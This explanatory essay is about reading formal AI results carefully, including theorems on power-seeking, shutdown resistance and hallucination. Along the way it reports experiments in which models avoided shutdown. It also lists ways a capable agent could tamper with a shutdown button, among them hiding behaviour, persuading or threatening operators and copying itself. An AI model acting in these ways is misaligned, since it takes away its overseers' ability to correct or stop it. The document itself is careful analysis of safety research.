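# Practices for stating what a formal result about AI does and does not show

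## What lies between a proved theorem and a claim about AI?

A formal result about artificial intelligence (AI) is a proved statement, such as a theorem, about a mathematical model of an AI system. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have proved such results about agents that seek power, agents that resist shutdown, agents whose choices are inconsistent, and language models that state falsehoods. A proof shows what follows from a set of assumptions within the model. Most readers want to know how real systems behave now or will behave later, and they treat the theorem as evidence about that. The strength of this evidence depends on premises that the proof does not establish. Authors, referees and critics have several practices for making those premises explicit.

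### The parts of a formal result

A formal result has four parts. Definitions fix what the terms mean, hypotheses are the conditions the theorem assumes, quantifiers such as "every", "some" and "most" fix how many cases it covers, and the conclusion is the statement that holds in those cases. These parts can overlap, because a definition can contain a hypothesis. If a paper defines an agent as something that always takes the best available action, its theorem about agents assumes perfect choice, even if that isn't listed as an assumption.

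Using a theorem to learn about real AI involves two more parts. The target claim is the informal statement about real or future AI that someone uses the theorem to support. The linking assumptions are the unproved premises needed to get from the theorem to the target claim. These assumptions may be plausible and may have experimental evidence behind them, but the proof does not support them. If one of them is false, the target claim could still be true, but the theorem no longer supports it.

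### A theorem about power-seeking

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued, without mathematics, that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things along the way, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues presented what they describe as its first formal theory; the details are in the 2019 preprint. The paper started a line of work that Turner later revised and that philosophers have criticised, so it is best read as a first step.

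The setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. There is a finite list of states. In each state the agent can see where it is and has some actions available, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action (possibly with some chance involved). A reward function R gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts: at γ = 1/2, a reward one step away is worth half as much as the same reward now. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

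R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy makes this sum as large as possible.

Turner and colleagues fix the map of states and actions and vary the reward function. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described the question roughly as whether, across a wide range of goals, dying is usually not the best way to achieve them.

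"Power" has a technical meaning here. The power of a state is the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from that state onwards. In the form that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives it,

power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\* is the value of an optimal policy under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can do nothing about that reward. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. A state from which an agent can satisfy many different goals has high power, and nothing in the definition refers to money, weapons or other people.

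"Most reward functions" also has a technical meaning. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions made by shuffling which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues say that one option beats another for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour the first option as favour the second. Versions that favour neither are not counted. "Most" therefore allows a tie, and a reward function that gives every state the same reward meets the condition because no version in its orbit favours either option.

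The result that covers shutdown concerns an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only the rewards where it eventually settles matter. Suppose it can reach at least two different states in which it could stay for ever. Then, for any one of these states and every reward function, at least as many shuffled versions of the function make it optimal to settle somewhere else as make it optimal to settle there. If there are three or more such states, the reverse statement is false. Designers often model shutdown as a state with no way out, and in that case the result implies that optimal agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also proved a companion result for every discount rate, but it needs a much more exact symmetry between the two parts of the environment being compared.

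### The example with three end states

An agent in a corridor can shut down, which puts it in an end state for good, or walk through a doorway into a room, where it settles in one of two end states, A and B. There are six ways to assign three distinct rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, to the three end states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) sets out the same count with the video game Pac-Man, where the three outcomes are death by ghost, a cherry and an apple.

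| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | enter, settle in A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | enter, settle in A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | enter, settle in B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | enter, settle in B |

The room holds the highest reward in four assignments out of six. Strictly, the theorem shuffles rewards over all five states, including the corridor and the doorway, which gives 120 assignments if the rewards are distinct. But the agent passes through the corridor and the doorway only once, so their rewards don't affect the average, and the room is the better choice in 80 of the 120, the same proportion.

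The proof starts with any reward assignment in which shutdown is best and swaps the rewards for shutdown and A, which makes A best. Different starting assignments give different results, so each assignment that favors shutdown has its own match that favors the room, and the room is best at least as often as shutdown. Swapping with B instead gives a second match, which is why the ratio is two to one. Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (2021) generalizes the argument to show that if a larger set of options contains n separate copies of a smaller set, something in the larger set is optimal in at least n out of every n + 1 shuffled versions of an assignment. A room with 99 end states would therefore hold the top reward in 99 assignments out of 100.

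Power behaves the same way. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one such number, and the doorway has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

For an agent that perfectly maximises average reward on this map, entering the room is provably optimal under four of the six assignments, and no experiment on a real system could overturn that. The count depends on these hypotheses, though, even in so small a case. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare the doorway with the shutdown state, and the count would fall to three of six.

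### What is still missing

The target claim most people have in mind is something like "advanced AI will seek power". In the abstract of a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) states a theorem that most reward functions have optimal policies which avoid deactivation. Two sentences later, Turner makes the target claim that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, "the agent would very probably resist correction". This claim replaces "most reward functions" with "very probably", which turns a count into a probability. It also replaces "optimal policies" with "the agent", and avoiding a state on a map with resisting the people who want to correct the system. Turner uses the verb "suggest" for this step, which is fair, and each substitution needs a linking assumption.

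The count applies to a trained system only if the system behaves like an optimal agent for its reward function. Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, but expected, without proof, that their main conclusions would carry over. Turner and Tadepalli then dropped the assumption of optimality. They treat the agent as any procedure that takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. Such a procedure is "retargetable" from shutdown to the room if some single shuffle turns every parameter that favours shutdown into one that favours the room. If so, at least half of each orbit favours the room. A perfect maximiser meets this condition, as does, trivially, an agent that picks its end state at random, but an agent that always shuts down, whatever its parameter, does not.

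This is a real gain, because a follow-up theorem now proves something that a linking assumption used to cover. It also needs a new linking assumption, that the training of real systems is retargetable in this sense, so that a different reward would have produced correspondingly different behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will be more retargetable. A related worry concerns the word "goal". In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training, and the resulting network need not pursue reward at all. Largely for this reason, Turner added a note in May 2023 to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

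The step from "four out of six" to "probably" assumes that the six assignments are equally likely. Suppose a company trains a system to accept shutdown and the training usually works, so that each of the two assignments that favour shutdown occurs 45% of the time and each of the other four occurs 2.5% of the time. The table is unchanged and the theorem is still true, but the agent shuts down in nine cases out of ten. In a footnote to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues point out that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and in their discussion they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Designers also tend to describe rewards through features, such as the number of parcels delivered, and many of the shuffled versions may be impossible to express in those terms.

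In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) builds a similar theory on decision trees but states the assumption more openly, in the set-up. The probability distribution over the agent's goals must be symmetric, meaning that any assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as any reshuffling of it. Tarsney says this represents ignorance about what the agent wants. That seems reasonable for somebody who knows nothing about the agent, but much less so for the people who trained it. Of the steps discussed here, the symmetry assumption looks hardest to defend as it stands, and Thorstad presses this objection hard.

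The example also involves no harm to people. The agent keeps its options open by walking into an empty room, and "avoiding shutdown" means choosing another path, since nobody in the corridor is trying to switch it off. Concluding that an agent "will take power from people" requires the further premise that, in the real world, keeping options open means taking control or resources away from humans. Turner and colleagues conjectured that it often would, but acknowledged that nobody yet understood formally when it does. Thorstad doubts this step, since an agent could just as well want to be in a good position to help people.

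A more basic question is whether the formal model resembles the world. Tarsney notes that the existing theorems assume a particular kind of environment and a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards collected step by step. Bostrom's informal claim covered a wide range of goals and situations, so a theorem about one kind of each can give it only limited support. Modeling shutdown as a single state matters in the same way, because the argument works by counting states.

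How many linking assumptions someone needs depends on the target claim, and people do not always say which claim they mean. The modest claim that avoiding shutdown serves many different goals stays close to the theorem. The claim that advanced AI will seek power needs all the steps above. For the claim that building such AI risks catastrophe, Tarsney identifies two more premises: that developers could not be confident before deployment that training had removed the tendency, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophic for humanity. Tarsney defends only the starting point, that power is useful for a wide range of goals, and leaves the other premises open.

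### Five practices

Five practices each address a particular part of this gap. Listing the hypotheses, including those inside the definitions, lets a reader see conditions such as "optimal", "finite" and "average reward" before applying the theorem to a chatbot or a robot. Stating non-implications, meaning stronger or nearby claims that do not follow from the result, helps keep readers from treating a result about "most reward functions" as one about "most AI systems". Writing the target claim as precisely as the theorem makes it easier to compare their quantifiers and notice when one involves a count and the other a probability. Exhibiting a countermodel, a case in which the stated assumptions hold and the claimed conclusion is false, proves that the claim needs a further assumption to link it to the theorem. Asking referees to check the fit between theorem and claim brings in someone who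 has not spent a year with the model and is therefore more likely to notice that nothing satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

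## What does a list of hypotheses tell the reader, and what does it leave out?

Most papers that prove something about AI list at least some of their assumptions. Naming an assumption lets a critic attack one premise instead of the whole argument. If the paper also explains what the assumption would mean in the world, people who can't follow the proof can judge whether it is plausible. If it says which real cases satisfy the assumption, readers can decide whether the theorem applies to a particular system.

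### Six conditions for an agent with a shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper's first theorem concerns a moment when the agent can influence whether the button is pressed. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. Trying to prevent the press lowers this probability to f, and trying to cause it raises the probability to h. The agent shuts down immediately if the button is pressed and continues otherwise.

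Thornley assumes that the agent can rank "lotteries", or probability distributions over whole courses of events. Six named conditions restrict that ranking and how the agent uses it. The last column of the table gives Thornley's view on whether engineers could keep an agent safe by building it to violate each condition.

| Condition | In plain words | Would breaking it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | How the agent ranks two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer | Some promise, but the known design has other failures |
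| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes that into account now | Such an agent could hardly be useful |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not care, in itself, whether it tampered with the button | The natural candidate, but it gives no real assurance |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If two prospects are equally good, moving probability from one to the other changes nothing | Perhaps trainable, but hard to see how it helps |
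| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Perhaps trainable, but hard to see how it helps |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X instead of Y | Such an agent would not act sensibly under uncertainty |

An agent that meets all six hypotheses will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the future in which the button is pressed.

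To see how the proof works, let f, g and h be 10%, 50% and 90%, and suppose the agent would rather stay on. Preventing the press gives it a 90% chance of staying on, leaving the button alone gives it 50%, and causing the press gives it 10%. Better Chances alone doesn't settle which option the agent prefers, because it only compares different chances of the same two things, and staying on after tampering is a different course of events from staying on without tampering. The proof therefore also needs Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which makes the two courses of events equally good to the agent.

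An agent that doesn't meet that condition can behave differently. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 0, and it subtracts 5 for tampering because it dislikes it. Preventing the button press is then worth 9 − 5 = 4, while leaving the button alone is worth 5, so the agent leaves it alone.

Thornley uses the list mainly as a guide for engineers. Nobody should be more confident that an agent won't tamper with its button than they are that it breaks at least one of the conditions in the paper's theorems. For each condition, Thornley asks whether people could train a useful agent to break it and whether that would help. No condition gets a clear yes to both questions.

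The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley proves a second theorem to show that few useful agents lack such a preference. It needs one more condition, Completeness, which requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefer more facts to fewer when the lifetimes are equal. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six.

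The shutdown theorem assumes more than its six named conditions. The situation is defined so that the agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, which means that tampering uses no time, energy or computing power. Thornley points this out before proving a third theorem, which allows tampering to use such resources. In describing the framework, Thornley also assumes that an agent reliably avoids any available action it likes less than another. Real systems often act inconsistently, and a reader who checks only the six conditions would miss this assumed link between preference and behaviour.

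Thornley also changed "show" to "suggest" between the abstract of a preprint, which said the theorems "show" that agents meeting innocuous-seeming conditions will often tamper with the button, and the published version. "Suggest" is right, because how often an agent has a preference about its button depends on facts about the agent that a proof can't supply.

### An objection to one condition

Because the conditions have names, a critic can say exactly which one to reject. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not challenge five of them, while noting that other philosophers reject several, and focuses on Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thorstad asks whether agents would resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe and someone has asked them to stop, which is a narrower question than Thornley's.

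Thornley's model does not include a human request for shutdown. Thorstad adds a step in which a human may make one before the agent decides what to do about the button. People who urgently want a machine off probably have a reason, so an agent that dislikes catastrophes may conclude from the request that continuing is worse than stopping. All six conditions can still hold in that case, and the theorem then implies that the agent will try to bring about its own shutdown.

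The other effect is that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes breaks the condition. It distinguishes between a history in which someone asked it to stop and it resisted, and one in which someone asked and it complied, so it is no longer indifferent to what it did about the button. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

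Thornley had already defended the condition against a related proposal, training agents to dislike tampering. The defence begins with the many ways a capable agent could tamper. It could hide behaviour that its operators would object to, talk them out of pressing the button, make promises or threats, enlist other agents, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that don't respond to the button. Training against each method might produce a general aversion to tampering, or only specific aversions that don't extend to new methods, and nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which has happened.

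Even a general aversion might be too weak. In the example above, the agent left the button alone because staying on was worth only 10. If an unusually good opportunity raises that to 100, preventing the press is worth 90 − 5 = 85, compared with 50 for leaving the button alone, so the agent tampers. Thornley's third theorem adds to this worry by implying that more patient agents will give up more early on to influence the button later. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to avoid being off tomorrow.

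Thorstad replies that people need to train this specific aversion only if agents are otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, which is a much stronger premise than Thornley's claim that full alignment is difficult. I think both are right about their own question. Thornley asks what could assure engineers that an agent is safe, and they lack that assurance as long as nobody can rule out that its aversion is weak or narrow. Thorstad asks whether the theorem gives reason to expect a catastrophe, and it doesn't without a further premise about how little agents will care about what people want.

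Experiments give some evidence about which real systems meet the condition. In a study Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models of the time, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. These models clearly responded to requests, as Thorstad's argument would predict. But the studies measured behaviour, not preferences, so they can't show which of Thornley's conditions the models break.

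Thorstad's summary of the theorem also shows why readers need the exact wording of each condition, not just its name. Thornley's Better Chances concerns strict preference. Thorstad renames it Monotonicity and requires only that, if X is at least as good as Y, a higher chance of X is at least as good as a lower one. An agent meets this weaker condition if it likes every uncertain prospect equally and ranks them all below certain survival and above certain shutdown. With chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, this agent has no preference among its three actions. The theorem therefore doesn't follow from the conditions as Thorstad words them, although the objection about shutdown requests doesn't depend on this.

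### When one assumption carries the word "likely"

Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to close a gap in the earlier power-seeking theorems, which count reward functions without considering how training selects among them. The paper assumes that training leaves an agent with some goal, represented as a reward function, and that the agent's behaviour during training was the best possible for that goal. Many goals usually fit the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, which fits both "get the coin" and "get to the end". When experimenters moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

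Suppose the trained agent is in a state it never visited in training, where it can either shut down or go on to other unvisited states. It collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some of the other states and collect their reward each time. The swapping argument from the corridor example then applies, with a repeatable state in place of A, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. How much weight is enough depends on the map. For a state that the agent enters on its third step and never leaves, the discount rate must be above about 0.62.

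With n repeatable states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar conclude from this count that the agent is "likely" to avoid shutdown, assuming that training is equally likely to pick any of the fitting goals.

They say so openly. Their conclusion lists six simplifying assumptions, and they ask other researchers to relax them and to find out how likely they are to hold:

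- the agent learns a goal;
- training draws that goal at random from those that fit;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- rewards are never negative;
- the agent gives high weight to the future;
- the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it saw in training.

Thorstad objects to the random draw. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time can steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that a decent person walks away, because people apply what they have already learned about theft and cruelty. Thorstad argues that current AI systems do something similar, because they learn features of situations and not just a separate value for each state. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

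This objection seems decisive against the assumption as stated. CoinRun, which Krakovna and Kramar use as an illustration, also counts against it. The agent pursued a simple feature that had been correlated with reward, whereas a random draw over unvisited states would give it arbitrary preferences. An agent could still learn the wrong simple feature and resist shutdown because of it, but we can no longer use the figure of n out of n + 1 to judge how probable that is.

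The list also omits an important modelling choice, which is that the agent gets a reward for shutting down only once. This makes shutdown less attractive from the start. In the model of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by contrast, an agent that has shut down stays in the shutdown state and collects its reward at every step, as it would in any other state.

The proof also appears to need a condition on what the agent could have done in training. Suppose the agent earned 1 point per step and always walked past a door without opening it. A goal that assigns 0 points to the room behind the door and 10 to shutdown fits this behaviour. Swapping the two makes the room worth 10 points per step, and a far-sighted agent with that goal would have opened the door. The swapped goal therefore doesn't fit the training and can't be included in the count. Krakovna and Kramar assume that swaps among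 unvisited states always preserve the fit. This is true only if the repeatable states were also out of reach during training, as they would be if the agent had trained on separate levels.

### Saying what each assumption asks of people

Conditions on preferences or rewards are hard to picture, but Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, states assumptions that readers can check against what they know about companies and engineers. The proposal is to give an AI the primary goal of being shut down and to make shutdown achievable only for an AI with dangerous abilities. Engineers would put the system inside two nested containers, or sandboxes, and place a shutdown button just outside the inner one. They would make the inner sandbox deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would be enough to break out of it. A less capable system could not get out and would fall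 back on being helpful.

Conitzer represents an AI by a list of its capability levels and assumes four things about every dangerous list. First, some lower level of capability is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Second, people at some point try out an AI between that level and the dangerous one, and finish evaluating it before building anything stronger. Third, that AI immediately breaks out and presses the button. Fourth, people then stop building stronger AI. If all four hold, development stops before anyone creates the dangerous AI.

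The proof takes two lines, and the useful part is Conitzer's discussion of its assumptions afterward. The assumption about escape requires designers to anticipate every dangerous capability when they build the inner sandbox. The one about trying out an intermediate AI requires that capabilities not jump suddenly past the warning level. The one about pressing the button requires the AI to have learned the intended goal and to act on it at once. As Conitzer describes elsewhere in the paper, this could fail if a model that had earlier learned to complete every objective put off its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. The final assumption requires that people not respond to a shutdown by strengthening the sandbox and trying again, which a company in a race would have a strong incentive to do.

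Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and says the aim is to show that a foolproof arrangement isn't easy. These explanations make it much harder to misuse the theorem as a reassurance. But a reader still has to work out how often developers have met any of the four assumptions, and Conitzer gives no case where all four held.

### Which environments does the theorem cover?

A list of hypotheses can be complete and correct and still fail the reader if the conditions are so technical that few people can tell which cases meet them. The power-seeking theorems are an example. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, states that its theorems "apply to stochastic environments", where chance partly determines what happens next. Its closing discussion adds that irregular randomness can make a central condition hard to satisfy. Both statements are accurate, because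 the mathematics allows chance but the condition often fails when chance is present.

A reader who had worked through the proofs argued in a long online forum exchange that this was misleading, and that the theorems generally don't apply to stochastic environments. The example was a version of Pac-Man with a ghost that moves at random. The proof has to pair the "game over" state with another state that the player can be certain to end up in, so that their rewards can be swapped. With a randomly moving ghost, the player can't be certain of ending up in any particular configuration, so the proof can't make this pairing.

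The corridor example shows the effect. Suppose the floor of the room is slippery, so that one time in five an agent aiming for A lands in B, or the other way round. Let the three rewards be 10, 9 and 0. Shutdown is best when it has the reward of 10, and also when it has the 9, because aiming for the 10 now brings only 8 on average. Shutdown is therefore best in four of the six assignments, the reverse of the original result. Shuffling rewards over all five states, as the theorem does, doesn't prevent this. With rewards of 0, 9, 9.9, 9.99 and 9.999, shutdown is best in 80 of the 120 assignments.

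Turner answered that the theorems should almost hold in environments that almost have the required symmetry, at least when rewards are uniformly random, and he sketched why. The slippery corridor supports this. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the room is still the best choice 60% of the time, compared with 67% on a dry floor. But the original theorem covers every set of rewards, and that stronger guarantee no longer holds in the slippery corridor.

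The reader made similar complaints about cycles and reversible actions. A loop through two states can only be swapped with another loop of the same kind, so an agent that has to keep circulating may have no outcome that can be swapped with shutdown. With reversible actions, the theorem may predict where an agent will end up but not which action it will take, because predicting the action requires that the two actions lead to separate sets of final states. If the agent can walk back out of the room and then shut down, the sets overlap.

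In one example, a car drives down a one-way street with five parking spaces, the last of which stands for shutdown. Staying in the first space keeps the most options open, so it is the "power-seeking" choice in the technical sense. But the best space is further along in four out of five cases, so most reward functions favour driving on. Turner agreed that power-seeking and optimal behaviour differ here, and pointed out that the theorem still correctly predicts that most drivers avoid the last space.

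Turner's defence was that the paper stated all the formal conditions, and that in practice he could apply the theorems to nearly any new environment he thought of. Turner and colleagues do give some guidance in the paper. They describe a "fork in the road" where two actions lead to separate final states, which they consider reasonably common when actions are irreversible. Shutdown meets this condition automatically, because an agent that has shut down can't go anywhere else. They also warn that their result about where agents settle does not cover how they get there. For example, a robot that tends not to stay idle in the middle of a room may still pass through it.

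The reader wanted only a short description of the environments the theorem covers and a reason to care about them, and counted about nineteen definitions that someone would have to learn to work this out alone. Turner accepted that the conditions needed a clearer explanation. The reader had the stronger argument here. When an abstract describes a result about "many environments", people are likely to assume that theirs is included, and only a specialist could have checked. Turner and Tadepalli stated one limit more directly in the abstract of their follow-up paper. They say that the earlier result is restricted to environments the agent can fully observe, and in the next sentence that the real world isn't one.

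### What software verification adds

Programmers who prove their code correct face the same problem, but they can also run the code and see what goes wrong. The seL4 project maintains a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, together with a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves as the specification requires. The project publishes the proof's assumptions in ordinary engineering terms, including that the hardware, the hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct. It also lists the hardware configurations that the proof covers, so a customer can check whether a particular machine is included. Readers of a theorem about power-seeking cannot yet do the same for a particular AI system.

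*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. None was in the communication protocols that the proofs covered, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems. The bugs were in what the proofs assumed to be correct: the specifications, the verification tools and, above all, the unverified code connecting the proved parts to the operating system and the network.

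That is good evidence that proofs work where they apply and that the assumptions are the place to look for errors. The evidence comes from only three research systems, and engineers can inspect the surroundings of such software much more easily than they can inspect an AI agent's goals. Still, the assumptions were concrete enough to test. The researchers built a toolkit to check the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

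## Does it help to say what does not follow?

Someone can know every hypothesis of a theorem and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the corridor example, a reader may understand that the agent maximises perfectly and that "four out of six" counts reward assignments, and still conclude that most trained robots would walk into the room. An author can block that inference with a statement of non-implications, naming the claim and stating that it doesn't follow.

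Saying what does not follow serves a different purpose from a limitations section. A limitations section describes what is weak or missing in a study, for example that the map has only five states, and leaves readers to work out which conclusions this weakens. A statement of what does not follow names the unsupported conclusion: "It does not follow that a trained agent would probably enter the room." A reader who can't judge how much a five-state map matters can still understand that sentence, and a journalist can copy it.

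An author should deny the nearest stronger claim that a sensible reader is likely to infer from the result, since denying a distant one protects nobody. The author should also explain why the inference fails, so that readers can tell whether later work has removed the obstacle. The caveat must appear where people first see the result. For most people that is the title, the abstract or somebody else's summary, so a caveat on the ninth page mainly reaches the readers who need it least.

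### Turner's cautions about power-seeking

Turner's work on power-seeking makes a good test because he kept revising what he said about it. In December 2019 he followed a post titled "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs" with a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. Two alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, had pointed out a problem with his interpretation of the theorem. As far as he knew, the proofs were sound.

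An agent's best plan sometimes passes up the state that gives it the most power. Turner showed this with an example Shah had suggested, refuting the tempting claim that an agent always heads for such states. Suppose you can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third, with the option of college afterwards. Trade school has more power because it keeps all three careers open. If each career's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a patient agent at trade school can expect the best of three, which averages 3/4, while an agent at college can expect the best of two, which averages 2/3. But two of the three careers require college, and going to trade school first only delays them, so two times in three the best plan is to go straight to college.

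The other problem was a theorem linking power to what agents tend to do. Under the theorem, a set of paths that contributes 2K times as much to a state's power as another set is at least K times as likely to be optimal. But a path's contribution is the chance that it is the best path, multiplied by how well the agent does on average when it is. With rewards between 0 and 1, that average lies between 1/2 and 1, so the contribution is little more than the chance in another form. Nobody could work out the contribution without already knowing the chance. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological".

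He said he would soften the language of the earlier post, and a December 2020 rewrite changed "Provably Instrumentally Convergent" in the title to "Often Robustly Instrumental". He also said it was still true that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man and put off ending a game of tic-tac-toe, provided they care about the far future almost as much as the present. This is a very good statement of what does not follow, because he denied the conclusion people were actually drawing and gave a reason anyone can check. Its weakness was that it appeared in a separate post.

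The denial in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is less useful. In the closing discussion, Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, then write that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Few people expect a theorem about finite maps to prove anything about superintelligence. Readers are more likely to assume that the result covers nearly every environment, or that it predicts the agent's next move as well as where it ends up.

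In comments on the seventh version of the preprint, the reader who raised the objection about randomly moving ghosts said they had also looked for a limitations section and found only that short passage. They argued that the title could still give the impression that the paper proved a core argument for existential risk from AI. A prominent critic of such arguments had apparently formed a similar impression from an earlier version. Turner answered that the cautions were in the introduction and the discussion of future work, that he had hedged more carefully than most authors he could think of, and that an author can hedge too much.

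Turner was right that the paper included the denial and that adding more has drawbacks. But the complaint was about where the denial appeared, since people cite a paper by its title and this title mentions no conditions on the environment. The exchange also revealed a related claim that nobody had denied. Turner and colleagues had written that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it reduces the available options. The reader objected that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, a mirror image favours a broken one. Turner explained that he meant most agents won't break the vase immediately, not that most will never break it. One more sentence in the paper making this distinction could have prevented the argument.

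Turner and Tadepalli came closer in the 2022 sequel. Near the end they write that their results do not prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world, and they list three situations in which the results are either not worrying or don't apply:

- the AI is aligned with human interests;
- its decision-making is not retargetable;
- its decision-making is retargetable only over immediate actions, and not over final outcomes.

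The second and third are good non-implications because each points to a condition that someone could look for in a real system. But in the conclusion, which comes directly afterwards, Turner and Tadepalli write that their theory suggests that, once training is advanced enough, "the trained agents will tend to seek power over the world". None of the three exceptions appears in that sentence or in the abstract. Both also leave out a further condition, that different rewards would instil different internal goals in a trained agent, which an earlier section had marked as speculation.

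When Turner presented the sequel online, he wrote that he had worried sharing it would make things worse. He had come to think that the usual fears about AI systems as utility maximisers were subtly misguided, and that the 2021 paper was badly wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent pursues. He has since added disclaimers about this to the 2021 paper, and in May 2023 he added the note calling one of his posts practically irrelevant to alignment.

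That caution weakened the target claim the most, and it came last. Turner could hardly have warned readers in 2021 about a mistake he was still making himself. Authors can rule out only the inferences they have noticed, which is a reason to ask outsiders what they take a theorem to mean before publishing it.

### A theorem about hallucination

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 4 September 2025), by three researchers from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, offers a mathematical account of the cause. It studies pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Developers then adjust the resulting "base model" in post-training, partly to make it more truthful.

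The theorem connects writing with judging. Take a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and some erroneous, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. A base model gives every text a probability, so anyone can turn it into a judge: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of erroneous texts. Then test the judge on a mixture, half drawn from the training distribution and half picked at random from the errors. In its simplest form the result is

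error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's mistake rate) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of erroneous texts) − δ

Here the error rate is how often the model itself produces an erroneous text. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to them.

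The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a wrong text, the model produces that text at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The reasoning is less direct when the judge rejects a valid text. The model has to give the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does, or δ grows. Each valid text below the threshold can have only a little of that probability, so the rest must go to errors.

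Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in training, and can answer only with a date. Of the 365 possible answers, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and makes a mistake on half the test. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 0 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The true rate is 364/365, also 99.73% after rounding, so the bound is nearly exact.

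Now suppose the model always answers "I don't know", and that this counts as valid, so the model never errs. The judge still rejects the right date, so twice its mistake rate is still 1. But the model puts all its probability on a reply that, we assume, never follows this question in the training text, so δ is 1. The right-hand side drops just below zero, and the theorem places no limit on this model.

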